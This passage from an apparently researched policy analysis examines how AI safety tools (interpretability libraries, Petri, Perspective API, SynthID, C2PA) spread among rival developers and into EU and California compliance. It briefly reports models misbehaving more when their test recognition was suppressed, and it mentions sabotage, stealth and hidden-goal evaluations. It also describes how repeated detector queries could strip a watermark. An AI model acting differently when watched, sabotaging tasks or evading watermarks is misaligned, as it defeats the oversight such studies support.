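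On arithmetic problems, the classifier scored 92 on a scale where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect, compared with 76 for the best alternative. On school math word problems, the scores were 70 and 63. But when the researchers set the classifier to catch 95% of the errors there, it also flagged about 80% of the correct steps. Zhao and colleagues think the method requires too much computation to be a practical checker and present it as a scientific instrument.

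Lin, Chanin and Hanna (2026) report in *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers* that Hanna and Zhao updated the library to support the type of transcoder Meta had used.

Google DeepMind has adopted Anthropic's methods, though not necessarily its code. For *Gemma Scope 2*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) trained cross-layer transcoders, an Anthropic design in which one feature can affect several later layers. They used Anthropic's measure of influence to compare them with simpler transcoders. Anthropic also relied on Google DeepMind's work, since circuit-tracer's first Gemma analyses used transcoders from the original Gemma Scope.

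Alibaba's Qwen team followed the general approach but trained its own dictionaries on its own data. It used the dictionaries to improve its models as well as study them. In one case, a model prompted in English began mixing Chinese into its answer. The team found a feature associated with Chinese, and suppressing it removed the unwanted text. The team also used such features in training to make the problem less common.

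The evidence for OpenAI is weaker. OpenAI worked with Neuronpedia, a shared website, on a viewer for a small model that writes Python code, but this doesn't show that it used a rival's library. circuit-tracer supports OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, but that doesn't mean OpenAI uses circuit-tracer.

Sharing has saved developers some work. For the joint post, teams from several organisations, including Anthropic and Google DeepMind, split the testing of eleven transcoder designs. They found that cross-layer transcoders generally outperformed simpler ones, and EleutherAI released training code that runs on modest hardware.

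Much of the other evidence of use comes from research papers that do not show what developers do internally. For example, *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026) uses TransformerLens to study how models from Alibaba, Google and Meta count characters.

### How a release steers research

Researchers tend to study models that existing tools already support. *Pando* (2026) tests interpretability methods on 720 specially trained copies of Gemma 2 2B. Google had already released the more advanced Gemma 3, but the researchers chose Gemma 2 2B partly because it was quick to work with and partly because Gemma Scope and circuit-tracer supported it.

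Researchers may study a tool because it is popular. *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (2026) examines whether AI-written feature labels still hold when the text changes language, script or wording. It mainly uses Gemma 3 with Gemma Scope 2 because its aim is to audit the tools researchers use. It repeats its main analyses on a Llama model with different dictionaries to guard against conclusions that apply only to Google's model and dictionaries.

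Research on syntax shows how heavily a field can concentrate on a few models. *The Grammar of Transformers* (2026), a review of studies of how language models handle grammar, found that 30% of the results concerned a single model, Google's BERT, and 58% concerned BERT or its variants. The review attributes this to BERT's early availability, strong performance and suitability for many questions. It also found that researchers are now choosing a wider range of models.

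There is less data on the newer tools. Users had generated more than 7,000 circuit-tracing graphs on Neuronpedia by August 2025, about ten weeks after the tool's release. This number indicates considerable interest but, like the download counts for safety classifiers, doesn't show how many people used the tool.

Until recently, the code for accessing models' internals limited which models people could study. TransformerLens had to reimplement each new model design, and Larson admits that support lagged behind the field. The project sought outside money for a solution through Manifund, a funding website. Version 3.0 connects to a model's existing code instead of reimplementing it, and supports 48 designs and about 9,000 models.

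Dictionaries are now the bigger constraint, because each one works only for a particular model and usually a particular layer. Lindsey and colleagues estimate that storing a 1-billion-parameter Llama model's activations on one billion tokens of text would take over 130 terabytes. Researchers can avoid storing everything at once, but training a full set of dictionaries still takes far more computing power than downloading one. A university group with a small budget will therefore often study whatever model a developer has already released dictionaries for.

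The choice of method can also restrict the choice of model. Gemma Scope 2 has SAEs and simple transcoders for Gemma 3 models of up to 27 billion parameters, but it has cross-layer transcoders, the design that Anthropic favours, only for the two smallest models, with 270 million and 1 billion parameters. A researcher who wants to use a cross-layer transcoder on a larger Gemma 3 model must find the computing power to train one.

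Anthropic and Google DeepMind therefore influence research in different ways. Anthropic has spread a method, but outsiders cannot use it on Claude because Anthropic does not release Claude's weights. Google DeepMind has given researchers a reason to study Gemma, and Google could benefit if they find faults or ways to improve it, although rivals can read the same papers.

Google DeepMind also suggests what to study. McDougall and colleagues list problems they want others to work on, including jailbreaks, hidden goals and misleading reasoning, and say they are less excited about new SAE designs. But they also ask researchers to compare SAEs with simpler methods and test claims about them, so they invite evidence against the tool as well as uses for it.

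A release can keep a method popular after its developer has turned to other priorities. *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* says that the Google DeepMind team has given fundamental research on tools like SAEs a lower priority, but hopes the dictionaries will still be useful. ARENA, a training course for new AI safety researchers, planned to switch its material to the new release. Its students may learn SAEs first because good teaching material exists, even if another method would suit their later work better.

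Outside researchers can still change the direction of this work, and those who disagree with Anthropic's approach can build on it or ignore it without asking permission. EleutherAI wrote its own circuit-tracing library, and a group called OpenMOSS extended the method to cover attention, which circuit-tracer holds fixed. Neuronpedia now hosts that extension.

### Why the influence falls on research more than safety reports

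Some safety reports include interpretability results. In its 2025 system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic reported that suppressing the model's internal representations linked to recognising a test made some kinds of misbehaviour more common. Anthropic was studying its own model with its own methods. The documented uses by Meta, Google DeepMind and Alibaba are for research or model development, and none involves a developer using a rival's library to argue that a model is safe to release.

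One reason is that circuit-tracer requires more access to a model than Petri does. Anthropic could run Petri on Grok because Petri only exchanges messages with a model. circuit-tracer requires the model's weights and a dictionary that fits them, so a developer of closed models has to do the work itself or give an outsider unusual access. A regulator therefore could not simply run the same analysis on every company's model.

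The results are also hard to compare. The Chinese-language feature that Alibaba suppressed is number 6159 in one dictionary for one model, and feature 6159 in a Gemma dictionary will mean something else. Two developers could both report a "deception" feature even if the first developer's feature responds to lies and the second's responds to stories about liars. Petri scores have their own problems, but they at least describe behaviour that outsiders can read in a transcript.

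McDougall and colleagues acknowledge that there is no agreed measure of whether a dictionary is good. In one of their tests, an AI model describes a feature and then uses the description to predict which texts will activate it. A high score means that the description predicts the feature well, but the dictionary may still not capture everything that matters for safety. A company that searched an incomplete dictionary for signs of deception could find none and be wrongly reassured.

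In their survey *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) say it is unclear whether current methods are good enough to catch the serious failures that behavioural tests miss. They propose a common framework for evaluating interpretability claims. Developers could adopt such a framework while keeping their own libraries and dictionaries. Whoever wrote the framework would then have more influence over safety reports than the makers of circuit-tracer or Gemma Scope have now.

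## Tools that rivals use but the developer still controls

A company that adopts Petri, Llama Guard or circuit-tracer can keep its copy. Google has let other organisations use two of its safety technologies but has not given them everything they would need to continue without it. Perspective API, from Google's subsidiary Jigsaw, scores text for toxicity and became the usual measure of it in AI research. SynthID, from Google DeepMind, hides a signal in AI-generated content that software can detect, and OpenAI and several other companies now use it. Some of the problems with these tools come from Google's control, but others would remain even if anyone could download the code.

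### How Perspective became the standard

Perspective runs on Google's computers. A user sends it a short text and gets back a toxicity score from 0 to 1, along with scores for five related attributes such as insult and threat. Jigsaw launched the service in 2017, and at its peak it handled 500 million requests a day. Publishers such as the New York Times and Vox Media built it into their comment systems.

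Jigsaw will close the service on 31 December 2026. Its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* cites advances in AI, reduced demand for a standalone tool and Jigsaw's move to new challenges. Jigsaw offers users no direct help switching to an alternative.

Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API*, call Perspective the de facto standard for measuring toxicity. They searched three research databases and found 241 papers that used or studied it.

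| What the papers did with Perspective | Papers |
|---|---|
| Compared it with other toxicity or hate speech classifiers | 83 |
| Evaluated language models | 61 |
| Measured toxicity in online discussion | 50 |
| Filtered training data | 29 |
| Criticised Perspective itself | 18 |

There is less evidence about how rival AI developers used Perspective. Google and DeepMind reported scoring their training text with Perspective and removing what it flagged, and Cohere, a competitor, reported a related method. Hartmann and colleagues do not name OpenAI, Meta or Anthropic among the companies that filtered data this way. But HELM, a public benchmark suite that compares models from many developers, used Perspective to score toxicity whether or not those developers had chosen the tool themselves, so a Google subsidiary's definition of toxicity helped to rank Google's competitors.

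Perspective spread partly because it was free and easy to use. It responded in a tenth of a second, covered 18 languages and needed no preparation of the text, and Jigsaw raised the request limit for researchers who asked. The timing also helped, because in 2017 Germany passed a law requiring platforms to remove clearly illegal content, and research on automatic hate speech detection was just beginning. Jigsaw published more documentation than most commercial providers, and the names of Google and Wikimedia, which had worked with Jigsaw on the early research, gave the tool credibility. It also outperformed academic classifiers on realistic data, although it did poorly in absolute terms.

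Once benchmarks included Perspective, researchers had another reason to use it. Unlike a developer that tests its model in private, a researcher who publishes a toxicity score needs earlier scores to compare it with. Hartmann and colleagues call this a network effect, and argue that many researchers used Perspective because it was the established reference point, not necessarily because it was the most valid measure.

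### Results that changed without notice

Jigsaw retrained Perspective's model from time to time, with good reason, since slurs and coded language change. But it published no version numbers and kept no log of changes. It announced updates only in an online group, and warned that it could not announce all of them there.

The best evidence of the resulting version drift comes from RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of sentence openings used to test whether language models continue them in a toxic way. RealToxicityPrompts used Perspective to label the openings. In a 2023 experiment reported by Hartmann and colleagues, Pozzobon and colleagues scored the same openings again with a later version. About 10,000 changed from toxic to non-toxic and 232 changed the other way, a net fall of 49% in the number labelled toxic, which implies that about 20,000 were labelled toxic originally. The openings were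 identical, so the whole fall came from changes to Perspective.

Drift on this scale can make a worse model look better. Suppose one lab reported in 2020 that 20% of its model's responses were toxic, and a competitor reported 12% for its own model in 2023. If the newer version of Perspective would flag only 10% of the first model's responses, the first model was the less toxic of the two by the newer measure.

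Pozzobon and colleagues also rescored the 37 models in HELM's toxicity benchmark and got a different ranking. The scores must therefore have changed by different amounts for different models, so nobody could correct the old results by subtracting a fixed number.

Many researchers added to the instability by turning the scores into yes-or-no labels with a cut-off such as 0.7, often without reporting the cut-off. At 0.7, a comment whose score fell from 0.71 to 0.69 after an update would change from toxic to non-toxic. Perspective also read only the first 501 characters of each text, a limit missing from the published documentation, so a long post with an insult in its last sentence could pass as harmless.

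After Perspective closes, nobody will be able to repeat an old measurement. To limit the damage, Hartmann and colleagues ran 77 public datasets through the service between May and August 2026 and published scores for 5.9 million pieces of text. Developers of new classifiers can compare their results with these scores. The record cannot supply scores for new text, and it shows only how the service behaved in those months. Because Perspective does not provide a version number, the researchers had to record the time of each request instead.

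### A measure with a loose definition

Jigsaw defined a toxic comment as one that is rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and likely to make people leave a discussion. But its instructions let the people who labelled the training data mark a comment as toxic if it was either rude or likely to drive people away, so the model learned a broader concept than the one users read about.

The link between toxicity and users leaving is also doubtful. Hartmann and colleagues cite a field experiment in which removing toxic posts from people's social media feeds reduced the time they spent there. Some readers leave when a discussion turns nasty, while others stay to watch or join in.

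The score itself is easy to misread as a probability. Jigsaw adjusted it to a dataset in which half of the comments were toxic, which is far more than on most websites. Suppose that a score of 0.7 really did mean a 70% chance of toxicity in that dataset. On a site where 5% of comments are toxic, the odds for a comment with the same score would be:

(5 × 70) : (95 × 30) = 350 : 2,850

That is about an 11% chance. A moderator who believed that 70% of comments with that score were toxic, and deleted them all, would mostly be deleting acceptable ones.

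Researchers also used Perspective to measure things it was not built for, including hate speech and political incivility. On tweets from the US Congress, its F1 score against human judgements of incivility never rose above 0.33 at any cut-off tested. It tends to miss hatred that takes background knowledge to recognise, and to flag people who repeat a slur to object to it.

Some of Perspective's errors affect particular groups. In Jigsaw's early tests, the sentence "I am a gay man" scored as toxic because it named an identity. Jigsaw published this finding and ran a public competition to reduce such errors. Researchers later found that Perspective flagged African-American English too often, and that it gave an abusive Hindi word a score of 0.10 when the same insult in English scored 0.97. Jigsaw did not document who had labelled the data, so outsiders can measure these gaps but cannot trace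 their causes.

Using Perspective both to filter a model's training text and to grade the model can hide such errors. Suppose the filter removes many harmless posts in African-American English. The model then learns less of that dialect and writes it less often. If the developer grades the model with Perspective, the missing dialect lowers the toxicity score, and the filter appears to have worked. A company that filters and grades its chatbot with Llama Guard can at least swap the filter afterwards, but text missing from the training data is much harder to put back.

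Perspective may not have been worse than its competitors. Hartmann and colleagues point out that its faults are unusually well known because Jigsaw published model descriptions, training data and its own bias tests, and that no comparable evidence exists for closed rivals.

### What a replacement would need

Hartmann and colleagues propose ten requirements for whatever replaces Perspective, five technical and five about governance. They think seven of these requirements apply to any shared measuring tool.

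| Requirement | What it asks for |
|---|---|
| Reproducibility | A citable version, and a record of the model, data and metric behind each result |
| Validity | A statement of what the tool measures and where it stops applying |
| Context | Scoring that can take account of the speaker, the target and the earlier conversation |
| Uncertainty | A score that reflects how far people disagree |
| Languages | Separate tests and published results for each language |
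| Independence | Open-source code, no control by one company, and separation from the models under test |
| Transparency | Open weights, training data and labelling instructions |
| Legitimacy | A role for affected communities in defining toxicity |
| Accountability | Continuous outside audits, with a public record of what changed in response |
| Sustainability | Several funders, so that the tool survives if one leaves |

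Publishing a model's weights would meet only part of this list. Llama Guard and ShieldGemma have open weights and let users supply their own definitions, but users rarely carefully track versions of the prompts that contain them. OpenAI's hosted moderation service is free, as Perspective was, and has the same weaknesses. Its 13 categories are fixed, and users call the model by a name ending in "latest", so OpenAI can change the model without changing the name. Hartmann and colleagues found no classifier that meets both the reproducibility and validity requirements.

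Parts of the solution exist elsewhere. EleutherAI's evaluation harness gives each test a version number, which contributors raise whenever a change would make new results incomparable with earlier ones. Meta handed Dynabench, a benchmarking platform, to the consortium MLCommons in 2022 instead of closing it. But a toxicity tool has some harder problems. To judge a comment in context, it has to collect more personal information about the writer and the target. It also needs frequent checking as language changes, and research grants usually end long before the tool stops needing maintenance. Hartmann and colleagues have not built or costed a replacement, so it isn't known whether any organisation could afford to meet all ten requirements.

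### How SynthID marks and detects content

SynthID is a set of related watermarks for different kinds of content. The signal is in the pixels of images and video and in the frequencies of audio. *Explaining SynthID* (Rijo, 2026) describes a mark that people cannot perceive but that a matching detector can still find after someone has cropped, compressed or screenshotted the file.

Text has no pixels to adjust, so the watermark has to work through the choice of words. Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) explains the process, which has three steps:

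1. The model works out which words could come next. After "The weather today was cold and", both "overcast" and "grey" would do.
2. Normally a random number settles the choice. With the watermark, a secret key and the preceding few words settle it instead. The choice still looks random to a reader, and the model never picks a word it would not otherwise have considered.
3. To check a passage later, someone with the key works out which words it would have favoured and counts how often the text agrees.

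Longer passages are easier to check, as a simplified example shows. Suppose a text has 20 places where two words would work equally well, and the key determines which one is used each time. Watermarked text matches the key in all 20 places. Text written by a person without the key would match in about half, and would match in all 20 only about once in a million passages.

Now suppose an editor rewrites ten of the 20 choices. About five of the new words will agree with the key by chance, which makes 15 in all. Unmarked text reaches 15 or more about 2% of the time, so the evidence is now weak. In a passage ten times as long with the same proportion of edits, about 150 of 200 choices would agree, which would happen in fewer than one in a trillion unmarked passages. Factual statements and computer code carry less of the signal because they often leave the model only one correct choice.

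The text version of SynthID is open. Google DeepMind published the method in *Nature* in 2024 and released the code. Hugging Face's *Introducing SynthID Text* describes adding the tool to Transformers, a widely used software library, with functions for applying and detecting the watermark. Google has not opened the image, video and audio versions in the same way, and other companies use them through partnerships.

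Anthropic watermarks Claude's text using a version of the published method with its own key, so it does not need Google to add or detect the mark. Although Gemini and Claude share a method, neither company's key can identify text from the other's model.

### What each user of SynthID depends on

OpenAI adopted SynthID for images in May 2026 through a partnership with Google and extended it to audio in July, according to *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (OpenAI, 2026). *Google is signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice* (Massin, 2026) also names Apple, the voice company ElevenLabs, the South Korean internet company Kakao and NVIDIA as partners.

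| Company and content | Source of the watermark | Who can check for it |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, images and audio | Partnership with Google | Anyone, with OpenAI's tool or Google's |
| NVIDIA and Kakao | Partnership with Google | Anyone, with Google's tool |
| Apple | Partnership with Google | Google has promised support in its tool |
| ElevenLabs | Partnership with Google | Not on the list for Google's tool in October 2026 |
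| Anthropic, text | Google's published method and Anthropic's own key | Organisations that Anthropic approves |
| OpenAI, text | OpenAI's own system, textGrain | Researchers and organisations that OpenAI approves |

Google's detection website was open only to selected testers for more than a year. *We're making it easier to identify AI-generated content globally* (Kohli, 2026) announced its general release in October. *Google's SynthID Detector gains public access and covers 4 companies* (Rijo, 2026) reports that anyone who signs in can use it, but that Google sets daily limits, bans bulk checking by software and keeps a signature of each upload for 24 hours. A journalist can check a suspicious photograph, but a social network could not use the site to screen every picture its users post. *Google's cross-model AI detection tool is finally available for all* (Simons, 2026) adds that support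 for Apple is coming.

Google therefore decides which companies' watermarks its public detector recognises. This matters because users may take a negative result to mean that a picture was not made by AI. The site covers four companies, so it will find no watermark in a picture from any other image generator or in a photograph from a camera. Heavy editing can also destroy a watermark.

A positive result is stronger evidence. In a 2025 test by Google DeepMind, SynthID-O, the version of the image watermark for outside partners, detected 99.72% of marked images under the worst alterations tested and wrongly flagged 0.1% of unmarked ones. The next best method detected 83.37%. At that false-alarm rate, a million checks of unmarked images would wrongly flag about 1,000. The public site may perform differently, and Google has not published accuracy figures for it.

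A developer can have good reasons to keep some control over detection. Someone with unlimited use of a detector could alter an image slightly, test it and repeat until the mark disappeared. Someone with the key to a text watermark could add the mark to a human author's work to discredit it. Abu-Fadel (2026) reports in *OpenAI starts text watermarking in ChatGPT and Codex for EU users* that one reason OpenAI gives for restricting its text detector is that it can flag unmarked text or miss marked text. Secrecy was less important for Perspective, although an open copy would have made it easier for abusive users to find wording that it missed.

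OpenAI's announcement does not give the terms of its partnership with Google, so it is unclear what would happen if Google ended it. OpenAI might be able to keep using the version it has, or it might have to stop marking new images. OpenAI runs its own checking tool, with an interface for developers, but that tool detects only marks from OpenAI's products.

To avoid depending on Google for text, OpenAI built textGrain to meet the EU's duty to mark AI-generated content. It reports that textGrain "matched or exceeded" the other methods it tested, including Google's SynthID. Because Google had published its text method, OpenAI could make this comparison more easily, and Anthropic adopted the method instead of writing its own. A technology that rivals can inspect and copy may become a standard for some of them while helping others replace it.

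### C2PA, a provenance record from a consortium

OpenAI uses SynthID alongside a standard that no single company owns. The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), a cross-industry group, maintains this standard, which specifies how to attach a cryptographically signed record to a file. The record, called a Content Credential, can list the tool that made the file, the time it was made, and any later edits. The signature lets any compatible program check who issued the record and whether anyone has altered it.

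A company signs a file with a private key that it keeps secret, and anyone can verify the signature with a matching public key, which cannot create signatures. C2PA can therefore let anyone check signatures without enabling forgers to sign files in OpenAI's name. Anthropic attaches the same kind of record to image files that Claude produces, and camera manufacturers and news organisations are also adopting the standard.

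A Content Credential is stored alongside an image's pixels, not in them, so it can be lost when the image is copied. If someone makes an image in ChatGPT and a friend posts a screenshot, the screenshot is a new file without the record, and a C2PA reader finds nothing. SynthID's signal may survive because the screenshot copies the pixels. The signal can show that the image probably came from OpenAI, but not when someone made it or what they changed, so OpenAI uses both.

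OpenAI has more say over C2PA than over SynthID. It sits on C2PA's steering committee and has added Content Credentials to images since 2024, but it has no announced role in deciding how SynthID develops. If Google changed the watermark in a way that OpenAI disliked, OpenAI could complain, negotiate or leave. If it left, it would lose the signal that survives a screenshot but keep the C2PA record, while a partner that relied on SynthID alone would have neither.

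C2PA is a consortium, but it might not pass all the tests in Circular A-119, because large companies can dominate a consortium. Even so, a company that depends on C2PA does not depend on the goodwill of one competitor.

### What downloadable code would have changed

If Jigsaw had released the weights of each version of Perspective, the closure would have been much less serious. Researchers could have kept running the version they used in 2020, just as adopters of Llama Guard 4, released in 2025, can keep running it. Someone would have had to pay for the computers, but researchers could still have repeated old measurements.

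| Problem | Would downloadable code or weights have prevented it? |
|---|---|
| The developer closes the service | Yes, though users would have to maintain their copies |
| The model changes without notice | Yes, for users who kept a fixed version |
| Outsiders cannot explain a bias | Partly, because they would also need the labelling records |
| The definition is vague or does not fit the task | No |
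| A whole field relies on one definition | No |
| The same tool filters the data and grades the model | No |

Changing a tool without users' knowledge creates a problem beyond the change itself. When Petri's default scenarios change, users can see the new ones and keep using the old ones, whereas Perspective's users could not refuse an update and often did not know about it. A downloadable model would not have helped researchers who always installed the newest version and did not report which one they used.

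With the model's weights, researchers studying bias could have run many more experiments, such as changing one word at a time to find out what triggered a high score. They still could not have told whether the bias came from the choice of comments, the instructions to the labellers or the labellers' own views. Hartmann and colleagues have therefore asked Jigsaw to release its labelling guidelines as well as its models. Releasing them would be useful even after the service has closed.

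Detoxify, an open classifier, suggests that opening Perspective's code might not have corrected its definition of toxicity. Anyone can download Detoxify and keep using the same version, but its developers trained it on data from Jigsaw's public competitions, so it learned much the same idea of toxicity. They warn in its documentation that it scores swearing as toxic whatever the author's tone or intent, and that it may be biased against vulnerable minorities. Opening Perspective might even have spread Jigsaw's definition further, since a free copy with no request limit would have suited researchers with very large datasets.

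Open code can also shift control from the developer to the company that adopts it. Because Google released SynthID for text, it cannot shut down or secretly alter Claude's watermark. But checking whether Claude wrote a passage still requires Anthropic's key. According to Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content*, the detector is available only to eligible organisations, such as regulators, news media and independent researchers, and to selected businesses, although Anthropic plans to widen access. A teacher without access to the detector could not check a suspicious essay using Google's code alone.

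## How a developer's tool enters its rivals' compliance

The European Union's AI Act and California's SB 53 use open terms such as "state of the art" and "best practices", whose meaning depends partly on what AI developers currently do. If most developers used a testing tool like Petri, regulators and courts could come to interpret those terms as calling for it, even though neither law requires developers to use a particular company's tool.

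A tool could reach that position in four steps:

1. A legislature requires safety testing but describes the method in an open term, because a detailed rule would soon go out of date.
2. A developer looks for a method that fits the term. A free tool that competitors and a government institute already use is easier to defend than one the developer's own staff have just written.
3. The developer publishes the result in a system card or other safety report.
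4. Regulators and outside graders read several reports with similar results and begin to expect one from every developer. A developer without such a result then has to explain why.

xAI published results from its Petri-based tool in the Grok 4.20 system card, and SB 53 lets a developer use a system card as the safety report that the law requires. But xAI mentions neither SB 53 nor the EU's rules in the card, so it doesn't show that legal duties led the company to Petri.

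### The open terms

| Source | Open term | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 55 | "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art" | Binding since August 2025, enforceable since August 2026 |
| Code of Practice for general-purpose AI | "at least the state of the art" | Voluntary |
| AI Act, Article 50 | "effective, interoperable, robust and reliable" marking | Binding since August 2026; older systems had until 2 December |
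| Code of practice on AI-generated content | Helps developers meet Article 50 | Voluntary |
| California's SB 53 | "industry-consensus best practices" | In force since January 2026 |

The duty closest to Petri's purpose is in Article 55 of the EU AI Act. It applies to developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", broadly the most capable models, whose failures could cause harm across the EU. These developers must evaluate their models with standardised, state-of-the-art tools. The evaluation must include adversarial testing, in which a tester tries to provoke harmful behaviour, as Petri's auditor does.

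Article 55's terms "standardised" and "state of the art" can conflict, because the method many developers share may not be the best one available. An unmodified copy of Petri might have a good claim to be standardised but a weaker claim to be state of the art, since both the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and Google DeepMind found it limited as a test of sabotage. Article 55 also does not say who must have standardised the tools.

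The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) gives developers a voluntary way to show that they meet these duties. Its signatories accept that they will often need state-of-the-art methods unless a less advanced one can conclusively rule out the risk. Google signed the code in 2025. Meta had declined to sign by August of that year, according to ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025). Daws (2026) reports in *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code* that in July 2026 OpenAI explained publicly how its safety work fits the code.

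*The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that since 2 August the Commission has been able to enforce these duties by evaluating models, restricting access to them and fining developers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million. Three weeks later the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, sent developers its first formal requests for information, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (Mätzler).

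Article 50 affects SynthID rather than Petri because it requires developers to mark AI-generated content in a way that software can detect. The amended text in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) makes the "generally acknowledged state of the art" part of the standard for their methods. A watermark that many companies use can reasonably be called generally acknowledged. The methods must also be "interoperable", which gives developers another reason to share one.

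SynthID has already gone further along this route than Petri. *Google is signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice on Transparency* (Massin, 2026) announces Google's signature, promotes SynthID and lists the companies that use it. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), an article in the Chinese business outlet Yicai, reports that OpenAI was among the first 180 or more organisations to sign, and that OpenAI described SynthID and the C2PA standard as its two complementary systems for tracing content. OpenAI has thus presented a competitor's tool as part of its response to a legal duty, though it built its own watermark for text.

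SB 53 is less demanding. California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12* requires a large developer to publish a framework describing how it approaches "incorporating national standards, international standards, and industry-consensus best practices". According to an analysis for the California State Assembly, this duty covers developers that have over $500 million in annual revenue and use extraordinary amounts of computing power, and the bill "does not prescribe any particular standards". Unlike Circular A-119, section 22757.12 sets no procedure for reaching an industry consensus. A tool from one developer that two rivals have adapted is weak evidence of consensus, but a developer could still cite it.

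Future laws could turn a test that developers adopted voluntarily into a legal minimum. In *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation criticises SB 53 for having no systematic way to check compliance. The group wants federal agencies to be able to set binding standards, which could draw on best practices that emerge from companies' own commitments.

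### The presumption of conformity

A de facto standard lacks the main legal advantage of a harmonised standard. Under Article 40 of the AI Act, a developer that follows a harmonised standard is presumed to meet the legal duties the standard covers (the "presumption of conformity"). The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that this shifts the burden of proof to public authorities.

Suppose the AI Office doubts that a developer has tested its model properly for sabotage. If the developer followed a harmonised standard for such tests, the AI Office has to show that the testing fell short. If the developer used Petri, the developer has to persuade the AI Office that Petri was adequate, even if the scenarios and transcripts are the same as they would have been under the standard.

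A standard carries the presumption of conformity only after the Commission has requested it, a recognised European body has written and adopted it, and the Commission has reviewed it and published a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal. A company cannot bypass this procedure by persuading its competitors to use its software.

But Petri has no competitor with this advantage. The harmonised standards now in preparation cover high-risk AI systems, such as those used in recruitment, not the general-purpose models to which Article 55 applies. MLex's *EU’s wait-and-see approach leaves standards for AI models up in the air* reports that the Commission is delaying work on standards for general-purpose models to test the Code of Practice first.

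The Commission can also write "common specifications", which carry the same presumption. But Article 41 allows this only after the Commission has requested a standard and the standards bodies have, for instance, refused the request or missed the deadline. While the Commission holds back the request, it cannot use this fallback either.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) states that the codes of practice "do not grant a presumption of conformity", and it removes the Commission's power to approve them through a formal legal act. Developers can still demonstrate compliance by relying on a code that the Commission has assessed as adequate. A developer that does not follow such a code must show compliance by other adequate means. Petri results can serve as evidence in either case.

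Petri could gain official status if its method entered a revised code or a formal standard. Under Article 56, the AI Office must encourage revisions of the codes in light of emerging standards, so wide use might help. A standards body, however, would decide what went into its own version and when to change it. Anthropic would gain recognition for its method but could no longer define the recognised version alone.

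### Industry custom in court

In a negligence case, a court asks whether the defendant took reasonable care. Industry practice is evidence of reasonable care but is not conclusive.

The best-known American authority is *The T.J. Hooper*, a federal appeals court decision from 1932. Two tugs lost two coal barges in a gale off the New Jersey coast. Neither tug had a working radio, so their masters missed weather forecasts that would have led them to seek shelter. Most tug owners did not supply radios at the time, but the court still held the tugs unseaworthy. Judge Learned Hand wrote that "a whole calling may have unduly lagged" in adopting new equipment.

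If an AI agent sabotaged a task and destroyed a customer's records, the customer might sue the developer. The developer could show that it ran the same Petri audit as its competitors, which is evidence of reasonable care. The customer could reply that published research had already shown that the default audit missed this kind of sabotage, and that a better version would have cost little. The customer could win even if no developer had used the better version.

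Custom can also count against a developer. If all its rivals audited their models for sabotage and it did not, a court could treat the omission as evidence of carelessness. Wide use of a tool therefore puts pressure on developers to do at least as much as their competitors, even though doing the same gives them only limited protection.

These arguments would be hard to make about Petri today, because two rivals with modified versions hardly amount to an industry custom. The California Legislature's *California SB 53* (2025) does not settle what reasonable care requires either. Its findings state that safety will depend partly on developers "taking due care" in proportion to foreseeable risks, but they do not describe the tests a careful developer would run.

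### Where the releasing firm could gain influence

A firm that releases a safety tool could influence its rivals' compliance by affecting what they measure, how they score it, when their tests change, which models they depend on, and what regulators expect. The evidence for these channels varies widely.

The best evidence concerns what developers measure. xAI's audit covers sycophancy, cooperation with misuse and remarks about being in a test, all of which Anthropic also tracks with Petri. Meta's *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* (2026) includes two Google DeepMind tests among its evidence on loss of control, the risk that people can no longer direct or stop an AI system. One measures stealth and the other situational awareness, a model's knowledge of its own circumstances. Muse Spark 1.1 passed two of the four stealth challenges, while Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro passed three and Claude Opus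 4.8 passed none. Muse Spark 1.1 scored 55.1 on situational awareness, up from 29.3 for its predecessor.

Meta therefore uses Google DeepMind's idea of stealth in its case for releasing its own model. But Meta chose the tests and combined them with others, including one that checks whether a model can carry out hidden tasks. Developers borrow measures from several competitors, so no single firm controls the list of measures.

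Most of the evidence suggests that rival developers don't simply adopt the default rubrics. xAI wrote its own scenarios, and Google DeepMind built a separate tool to test for sabotage. xAI does not publish the wording of its rubric, so the possibility that it kept some of Anthropic's definitions can't be ruled out. A small developer with no safety team would be more likely to accept the defaults, but there is no documented case of one using them to meet a legal duty.

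A developer that controls when its safety tool is updated could use the timing to disadvantage rivals. SB 53 requires developers to publish their safety results no later than the release of a new model. If an update came out a week before a rival's launch, the rival could have to choose between rerunning its audits in a hurry and publishing results from a superseded version. The company that wrote the update would have had time to prepare. At least one rival has moved to a new version quickly, since Anthropic published Petri 2.0 in January 2026 and xAI reported results from a tool based on it in April. There is no evidence that Anthropic has timed a release to disadvantage a rival, and Meridian Labs now decides when new official versions appear.

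Relying on the releasing firm's paid models creates a more immediate problem. If a developer uses Claude as the judge, it sends Anthropic transcripts of how its unreleased model behaves. These could show the model's weaknesses, the tools it can use and how well it handles long tasks. A contract can restrict what Anthropic does with the data, but some developers may not want a competitor to hold it at all.

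Terms of service could also be an obstacle, because AI companies commonly forbid customers to use their models to build or train competing ones. Such a clause is unlikely to be aimed at a developer that only tests a finished model. It is less clear whether the clause applies if the developer uses the judge's scores as a reward signal in training, since the competitor's model would then be helping to train its rival.

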